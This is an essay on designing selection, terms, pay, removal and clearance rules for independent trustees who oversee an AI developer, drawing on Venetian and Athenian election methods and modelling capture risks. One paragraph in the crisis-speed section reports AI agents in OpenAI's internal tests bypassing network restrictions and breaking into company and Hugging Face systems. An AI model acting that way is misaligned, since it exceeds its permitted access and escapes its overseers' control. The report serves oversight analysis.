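An auditor can change with every assignment, but a trustee needs time to learn the job. Short terms limit the damage a bad trustee can do, but they also make it easier to replace the whole body quickly. For example, if a developer gained control of the outside office that fills a trust's five seats, and vacancies were spread evenly over time, shorter terms would let the developer replace all five trustees sooner.

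| Term | When a trustee needs reappointment | Longest wait before the developer's allies fill three seats |
|---|---|---|
| One year, renewable | Every year | About 7 months |
| One year, once only | Never | About 7 months |
| Five years, renewable | Every five years | 3 years |
| Five years, once only | Never | 3 years |
| Ten years, once only | Never | 6 years |

Whether terms should be renewable depends on who decides on renewal. Avis and colleagues cite evidence from two offices where the public decided who stayed. They report that Brazilian mayors in their second and final term were much more corrupt than mayors who could still be re-elected, and that a study of US governors estimated that term limits made voters 6% worse off.

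The public has no say in the yearly reappointment of Anthropic's trustees, so the trustees are more like Xu's colonial governors, who raised less revenue while a friend controlled their next appointment. Renewable terms make sense for AI stewards only if someone independent of both the company and the other stewards decides who is reappointed.

Venice's preference for old doges worked as an informal term limit. Smith, Crowley and Lequizamon (2018), in *Long Live the King?*, argue that this avoided three problems with formal term limits: a powerful leader can abolish them, electors can't adjust them to suit the candidate, and they make the leader think less about the long term. CRAN's *Using dogesr to work with Venetian doges tenures*, a guide to software for studying the doges, dates the shift towards older doges to the closing of the Great Council in 1297.

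An older steward may also care less about her next job. But fewer people near retirement have worked on recent AI systems, and age brings health risks. In the 1640s, Venice gave the elderly doge Francesco Erizzo command of its fleet, and he died before he could sail.

A single term of about five years seems a reasonable compromise for trustees, with one seat opening each year. Five years gives them time to learn, and a single term means they don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Staggering the terms would also give outsiders a few years to notice if the appointing office were captured.

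### Pay and the next job

A single term makes a steward's next job more important, because she knows she will have to leave. A ban on later employment would have prevented Cuéllar from leaving Anthropic's trust for a senior job at the company.

US law bars governors of the Federal Reserve from working for a member bank for two years after they leave, unless they have served their full term. The exception gives governors a reason to stay, but a similar one would be risky for AI stewards, because a company could promise a job that starts the day the term ends.

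A ban that covers only the developer being overseen would rule out few jobs for a steward, but one of the developer's investors or suppliers could offer the job instead. Extending the ban to those companies and to competing developers would prevent more of these offers, but it would exclude a machine-learning researcher from much of her profession. Many of the best-qualified candidates would then refuse to serve.

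Paying former stewards during the ban would make it easier to accept. Paying five of them $500,000 each per year for two years would cost $5 million, which a levy on developers could easily cover. The ban should include consulting work, grants and gifts of shares, since any of these could replace a salary. Even then, a company could reward a steward after the two years ended, if she trusted it to do so.

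Pay during the term should be fixed in advance and come from a fund the company does not control. Good pay isn't enough without supervision. Di Tella and Schargrodsky, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Accuracy bonuses would not work for trustees. In Gujarat, someone could repeat the auditors' measurements within weeks. But it may take years to learn whether a trustee was right to oppose a release, and if the model is never released, nobody may ever know.

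### Who can remove a steward?

Some stewards will have to leave early because of illness, a bribe or a hidden shareholding. Anyone who can remove a steward can also threaten to do so, so it is best to give that power to someone with little to gain from an empty seat.

| Who decides on removal | Main danger |
|---|---|
| The company | It can dismiss anyone who objects to a release |
| The other stewards | A majority can expel the minority |
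| Whoever appointed her | They can replace her with someone more obedient |
| A government minister | The minister can use the threat in disputes with the developer |
| A court | Cases can take months or years |
| A panel drawn by lot for one case | Its members may know little about the work |

Athens came close to the last of these. Any citizen could accuse an official, but a jury drawn by lot decided the case, and the jurors did not choose his replacement. They had little to gain from convicting him, at least as a group.

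An AI trust could use a similar panel or a court, as long as whoever removed a steward had no say in choosing the next one. The panel or court should remove her only for reasons written down beforehand, such as bribery, incapacity or an undisclosed financial interest, and never for how she voted. The company could submit a complaint like anyone else. These protections would mean little if her colleagues could decline to renew her term each year without giving a reason.

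A developer might still benefit from the empty seat, so the trust should have a reserve steward, chosen and vetted in advance, who can take over the day someone is suspended. If the panel clears the suspended steward, she should get her seat back, as Athenian generals did when they were acquitted.

Athens discouraged weak accusations by fining a prosecutor 1,000 drachmas if he won less than a fifth of the jury's votes in a public case. A fine would hardly deter a large AI developer, which could also get someone else to complain on its behalf. Publishing each failed complaint, along with who paid for it, would probably work better.

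## Building a selection procedure for an AI trust

No single device blocks every route to capture, so a trust would need to combine several. The procedure below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company has adopted anything like it. Suppose a trust has five seats and elects most of a developer's directors, as Anthropic's does.

1. Several unconnected professional bodies compile a pool under a published rule, such as ten years' work in AI research, computer security, statistics, law or the regulation of dangerous technologies. People who own shares in the developer or recently worked for it stay on the list but can't serve yet.
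2. Everyone in the pool sits a supervised test, which examiners mark anonymously. Those who pass and are free to serve can either stand for the vacant seat or act as electors, but not both in the same year. Say that there are 600 electors.
3. Officials freeze the list of electors and draw nine of them, using a published formula and random numbers that nobody could know in advance.
4. The nine elect a college of 45, each of whom needs seven approvals. A new draw reduces the 45 to nine, who elect another 45, and the same thing happens once more. No two members of a college of nine may have the same employer or main funder.
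5. The last 45 spend a weekend in isolation, question the candidates and vote yes or no on each of them in secret. The candidate with the most approvals wins, as long as at least 23 electors approve.
6. The winner serves a single term of five years. One seat opens each year.
7. When a trustee leaves, auditors chosen by lot examine her finances and her contacts with the industry. They do so again two years later, when her ban on working for AI companies ends, and she receives the last part of her pay only after that second audit.

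### Making the steps fit together

The timing of the random numbers matters more here than in a single draw. If the nine already knew the numbers for the next draw, they could calculate which positions on the list of 45 it would pick and put their friends there. Officials therefore have to freeze each list before anyone can know the numbers for its draw. State lotteries are too slow for this, so the organisers could use a public randomness beacon and name the exact release beforehand.

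A college of nine may also fail to agree. Molinari contrasts Venice, where factions usually reached agreement, with Genoa, where stronger clans found it harder to cooperate and the city more than once had to call in an outside authority. People who work on AI risk may be more like the Genoese. If the nine have not finished by the end of the day, a simple fallback is for each of them to name five people, for a total of 45. Each faction would then get places in proportion to its numbers among the nine, but some people would enter the college with only their nominator's approval.

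The illustration leaves out the quotas that citizens' assemblies add to the draw, because they could make bribery easier. *Maximally Random Sortition* points out that the method designed to give volunteers the most equal chances under quotas picks from only a few possible panels. A briber who worked out which panels those were would have far fewer people to approach. The only rule in the illustration is the one about employers and funders, which officials can apply by skipping anyone who would break it and drawing again.

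### What a bloc could win

To test the procedure, suppose the electors form two disciplined blocs, each with its own candidate, and a fresh Venetian-style election fills each seat. The table shows how the larger and smaller blocs would do.

| Bloc's share of electors | Chance of winning each seat | Majority of the five seats | All five seats | Majority of the seats if all electors vote by majority rule |
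|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.3% | Almost never | Never |
| 30% | 19% | 5% | 0.02% | Never |
| 40% | 33% | 21% | 0.4% | Never |
| 55% | 58% | 65% | 7% | Always |
| 70% | 81% | 95% | 36% | Always |

Under majority rule, a bloc with 55% of the electors would take every seat. Under this procedure, it wins 58% of the seats on average, and its opponents have a 93% chance of getting at least one trustee. One trustee can't outvote four, but she can read the same documents as the others and object to their actions.

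The drawback is that a 30% bloc controls the trust about 5% of the time. The risk also accumulates because elections are annual. A bloc that kept its 30% would have about a 14% chance of holding a majority at least once in the first ten elections, and about a 30% chance in the first twenty.

Requiring four votes out of five to elect a director would cut the 30% bloc's chance of control from 5% to 0.5%. But any two trustees could then block an appointment, and the bloc would have at least two seats 23% of the time. Since a developer can benefit from an empty seat on its board, three votes seem safer for electing directors. Four votes would suit decisions that can wait, such as changing the trust's own rules.

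### A supplier buys electors

A chip supplier that wants a trust friendly to fast growth would need about 77% of the electors, or 462 people, for a 90% chance of winning the next seat. For a 90% chance of a majority on the trust, it would need only about 394, because it could lose two of the five seats. But it would have to keep all those electors loyal through five yearly elections, and among so many people, someone would probably report it.

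Repeated draws make it hard for a briber to wait until the decision-makers are known and then bribe only them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives the example of Algorand, a blockchain network that picks a new group for each step of a decision so that nobody can target the members. In the illustration, each college of nine holds power for only a few hours, in isolation.

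The supplier would do better to approach the trustees than the electors. The trustees are public figures for five years, and the supplier needs to win over only three of them. If they vote on directors by secret ballot, the supplier can't easily check who kept a promise, and the exit audits might uncover a payment or a job. Neither safeguard would work against a supplier that never made an offer but had a reputation for rewarding its friends. This is the weakest point of the procedure, and Anthropic's trust has the same weakness today.

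### The company steers the pool

A developer could try to influence the test instead of the election. Suppose 1,000 people apply to join the pool and 200 of them favour the developer. If a fair test passes 60% of each group, the developer's supporters make up 20% of the electors. If the developer gets the examiners to treat its safety methods as the correct answers, the test might pass 80% of its supporters and 40% of everyone else. Its supporters would then be a third of the electors, and their chance of holding a majority on the trust would rise from 0.3% to about 9%, even though every draw was fair.

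The organisers could publish pass rates by type of employer, which would make a large gap obvious. They would still have to explain the gap, because people who have worked at a developer may know more, and the developer would certainly argue that they do.

The company could also use the conflict-of-interest rules to exclude its strongest critics from the electorate. It could offer them research grants or consulting contracts, and anyone who accepted would have to stand aside. Unlike the Medici, who controlled whose names were in Florence's election bags, the company would not have to alter the list itself. Critics can refuse, but a university department short of money may want them to accept. A short waiting period would reduce the harm, since people who took a small grant could return to the electorate after a year.

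Anthropic's trust is easier to steer than this, because it consults the company about new trustees and has no formal pool of candidates. Even if the company suggests good candidates in good faith, it will have some influence over who joins.

### A government threatens the members

A threat uses few resources unless the government has to carry it out, so a government can threaten five trustees as easily as one. Random selection offers little protection once the government knows who the trustees are.

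Suppose each of five trustees has a 30% chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, there is a 16% chance that three or more do. If they all share a weakness, such as working for universities that depend on the same government's grants, that chance could approach 30%. The trust could allow at most two trustees whose income depends on the same government. A similar limit on citizenship would be harder to set, especially if the trustees had to see classified material.

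Even trustees who resisted pressure could not stop the government of the developer's own country from bypassing them by pressuring the directors or changing the law. The trust could at least make private pressure easier to expose by requiring trustees to file a report with a court each time the government approached them. The court would publish these reports after a fixed period. Governments also have good reasons to give AI developers orders, and the trust should obey lawful public orders like anyone else.

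### How other proposals choose members

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a guide for companies that want a separate body to advise or restrain them. It suggests that a special committee should usually choose the first members, and that later members would be more independent if the body chose them itself. Meta's Oversight Board, which decides disputes about content on Facebook and Instagram, does roughly this, and also lets the public suggest candidates. Letting members choose their successors keeps the company from changing the body's direction over time, but it leaves the members free to choose people like themselves.

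Their advice on removing members is close to the rule Athens suggests. They would require a special majority and a special reason, and would not allow removal for a substantive decision. Their two examples of failure show the limits of good selection. Google closed its AI ethics council a week after announcing it, partly because of protests against two of its appointees, so a better appointment process might have saved it. Better appointments would not have helped the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. They were willing to object but had no power to stop the plan.

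Conti and Seele's *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023) proposes filling ethics boards by what it calls qualified informed lotteries. This two-step model combines a random draw with the kind of public deliberation that citizens' assemblies use. Conti and Seele hope it will reduce the industry's influence and stop companies from using ethics boards as a façade. A lottery should reduce that influence because companies can't choose sympathetic members, but it does less to prevent a façade, since a company can ignore a randomly chosen board as easily as any other.

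Other proposals would put ordinary citizens in charge of broader questions. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, wants people chosen by lot to help shape how AI develops. It argues that the technology's owners, experts and politicians can't settle such political questions alone. It cites a count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021. DemocracyNext has no active project on AI. One Project's *How to Make AI* also recommends assemblies to set AI's rules.

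In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a panel of 100 Americans, drawn by lot for two years and briefed on AI for three months. The panel would then choose three "constitutions" (documents that set out how a model should behave) from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could sell a model to the federal government only if it had trained the model on one of the three.

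The narrow task is a strength, because choosing among finished drafts takes less knowledge than writing one. But the council's members would be known targets for two years. Experts from government and industry would prepare their training, and a federal agency would analyse the drafts. Anyone who wanted to influence the result could therefore try to shape the briefing, a risk Bagg warned about for randomly chosen legislatures. Letting opposing advocates brief the council would reduce it.

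By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) relies on appointed experts. For a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), it recommends a civilian-led board of people who understand how control over AI could be lost. Appointments would follow the example of US nuclear safety bodies, and no party could hold more than three seats. If the board had five members, like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one party could still hold a majority. The proposal acknowledges that AI expertise is much less clearly defined than nuclear expertise, which gives whoever makes the appointments more room to favour allies.

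Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, pay more attention to capture. They want an independent body to judge whether AI companies have shown who can stop a dangerous system. It would have five to seven members from different fields, such as AI safety, public health and law, each serving a three-year term. Companies and investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%, so it would need at least five contributors. The suggested terms don't specify who appoints the members, and they let a majority of the other members remove any member. On a body of five, three allies could remove their two opponents one at a time.

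Some writers would rather change who owns or runs AI than who sits on a company's trust. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a joint project by several countries. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, think there are better ways to make AI more democratic than public ownership of AI company shares, though they do not oppose it outright. Someone would still have to choose the people who ran such a project or voted publicly owned shares.

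*How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) gives a detailed plan for choosing who decides how a fund votes its shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 29% of the votes at a typical large American company, on behalf of investors who mostly have no say. The plan would draw 150 of a fund's investors by lot each year, with larger investors more likely to be picked. Over two weekends, they would write guidelines for the fund's votes on social and environmental questions. At first the fund could overrule the guidelines, but it would have to explain why in detail.

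Such an assembly would have little direct power over most frontier developers, because the founders hold so many votes. It is more useful as a guide to cost, which Hart and colleagues put at about $1.1 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of the fees Vanguard earns from its S&P 500 index funds. A weekend with 45 electors would presumably cost much less, although the pool and the test would add to the cost.

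### Competence

Random draws could give the choice to people who judge poorly. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* explains that if voters' judgements are independent and each vote carries the right weight, leaving out useful voters makes a correct decision less likely. A draw of nine from 600 leaves out nearly all of them. The rounds of approval recover some of the excluded voters' knowledge, because the nine can choose people whose judgement they respect.

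Hart and colleagues answer the same worry by separating technical questions from moral ones. Their investors could decide whether to accept a lower return so that animals suffer less at slaughter, but would not work out how to hedge against interest rates. Choosing a trustee falls between the two. Electors have to judge both a candidate's character, which needs no training in machine learning, and whether the candidate understands what could go wrong. The test helps with the second judgment. But using experts as electors has a drawback. Hart and colleagues argue that ordinary people are hard to capture because they have no relevant expertise to sell to a future employer. The 600 do have such expertise, so this protection would not apply to them.

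Direct appointment can also select very capable people. Anthropic points out that Ben Bernanke, one of the current trustees, won a Nobel Prize in economics and led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. A group of 45 electors might not have found anyone as experienced. The argument for the procedure must therefore be that it makes capture harder, even if the average trustee is a little less distinguished.

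### Security clearance

Only the five trustees and perhaps a few reserves need clearance to see secrets, because the electors judge candidates, not AI models. Officials could start the clearance checks as soon as people declare themselves candidates and finish them before the first draw.

This gives the government a veto, because it can refuse clearance to a candidate it dislikes or withdraw it from a trustee who annoys it. The government should have to give reasons for each refusal, and a court should be able to review them. A trustee who loses her clearance should keep her seat and her vote, and work from summaries until the court decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a related rule for records of important decisions, which would allow a record's contents to be kept secret but never its existence.

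Anthropic's trust met its need for security experience by appointing Richard Fontaine, who, according to Anthropic, had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. A lottery can't guarantee a trustee with such experience. The trust could tell the electors which skills it lacks, but reserving a seat for former security officials would limit that seat to people with close ties to one government.

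### Speed in a crisis

Even if the selection procedure takes a week, the trust can act in an emergency, because four or five trustees are always in office. They may need to replace a director or fill one of their own seats quickly. They could keep a list of vetted replacement directors, and use a shorter election for an unexpected vacancy on the trust. From 1273, Venice used a short election like this for its magistrates, in which nine men chosen by lot elected the winner with six votes. By Molinari's formula, a 30% bloc would win such an election about 14% of the time. That seems acceptable for a trustee who serves only until the next regular election.

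Meeting rules also affect whether a trust can act. Schuett and colleagues warn that a body can't respond to an emergency if only the company can call a special meeting, and that setting the voting threshold or quorum too high makes the body likely to do nothing. Meta's Oversight Board requires eight weeks' notice for meetings in person but only two days for remote ones, and less in an imminent emergency. An AI trust could let any two trustees call a meeting at a few hours' notice.

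In at least one recent incident, recognising the problem was harder than deciding quickly what to do about it. In 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the UN's scientific panel, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A faster trust could not have acted on a problem nobody had recognised. Other incidents might leave only minutes to respond, which is too little time for any committee. For those, the company needs automatic limits set in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading after a large fall.

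Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think these assemblies could keep up with AI. Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, suggests having several citizens' juries work in parallel on different aspects of AGI, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. But his main example, France's climate convention, met for seven long weekends, which is fast compared with a parliament and far too slow for deciding whether to release a model next week. DemocracyNext instead suggests that slowing things down may be useful in itself.

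### Legitimacy with the public

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticises the document that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models because no democratic body authorised it, however thoughtful and open it may be. The same criticism would apply to an elaborate election that a company had designed for six hundred experts, since they are not the public.

Hart and colleagues distinguish three things that can make power legitimate: who decides, how they decide, and how well things turn out. The illustrated procedure does fairly well on how they decide, since anyone can check the draws and read the rules, but it does badly on who decides.

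A larger citizens' panel could help by setting the trust's instructions every few years. Citizens would decide how much risk the public should accept from a new model and what the public should get in return, and the trustees would choose directors willing to follow those instructions. A panel of 150 that required 60% support would rarely misrepresent the public by chance. Hart and colleagues calculate that a position with 49% public support would pass such a panel only 0.1% of the time. A panel of 100 that required a bare majority would pass it 38% of the time.

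That calculation assumes that the people who take part are a fair sample, which is the hardest condition to meet. Hart and colleagues would not set the agenda until after the draw, so that environmentalists, for example, could not volunteer for a meeting about the environment. The organisers of a panel on AI can't hide its subject, so they would have to ask invited people about their views beforehand and balance the panel accordingly, even though some might lie.

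OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* says that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but adds that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A panel drawn from one country would only partly meet that standard.

### Company law

American corporate law does not seem to rule out such an election. Anthropic's trust already elects directors through a special share. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that the trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission. The agreement governing a trust like this could also set out how it fills its seats.

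The law limits what the electors can ask for. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. A trustee could therefore choose a director who takes safety seriously, but that director could not simply follow the trustee's orders. Courts usually leave directors wide discretion unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public interest against profit. But as Anthropic points out, that legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public, which is why it created the trust.

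Enforcing the procedure is harder. If the trustees skipped the draw and appointed a friend, someone would need the right to take them to court. The agreement could give any elector that right and require the electors' approval for changes to the procedure. Neither provision would help if shareholders or founders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that an agreement could leave trustees without real power even if nobody intended it.

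### Why would those in control accept it?

Most AI developers probably wouldn't adopt such a procedure at present. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose any body that can bind them, because it would reduce their power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 AI developers and found that only Anthropic clearly had an additional oversight body outside its board. Most of the others would need to create a trust before a better way of choosing its members could help.

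Customers might give developers one reason to accept independent trustees. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks can adopt AI more quickly if they can show who checked it and who could have stopped it, so a well-supervised developer should win business. They admit that this works only if buyers ask for such evidence. Governments could create that demand by making independent trustees a condition of public contracts, much as Frazier proposes for constitutions.

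A developer may also fear falling behind competitors if it accepts restraints alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the most demanding commitments should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do. Banks have supervised one another by agreement. In the nineteenth century, when the United States had no central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But those banks had an immediate reason to cooperate, since a panic at one could bring down the others. AI companies might have a similar reason after a serious accident, but it is less clear that they see one now.

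Founders might agree more readily to a procedure that starts after they have left. Anthropic's founders will lose their special share once most of them have left, and they can't know who will be running the company by then. They could commit now to electing trustees this way from that date, which would do little to reduce their present power. But the most dangerous decisions may be made before the procedure takes effect.

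A more useful start would be to fill one seat this way and leave the other four as they are. If the election went badly, the other trustees could outvote the new one, and everyone could see whether the pool was broad enough, whether the colleges agreed in time and whether anyone tried to interfere. If the trust then filled one more seat each year by the same method, trustees chosen this way would have a majority two years after the first election.
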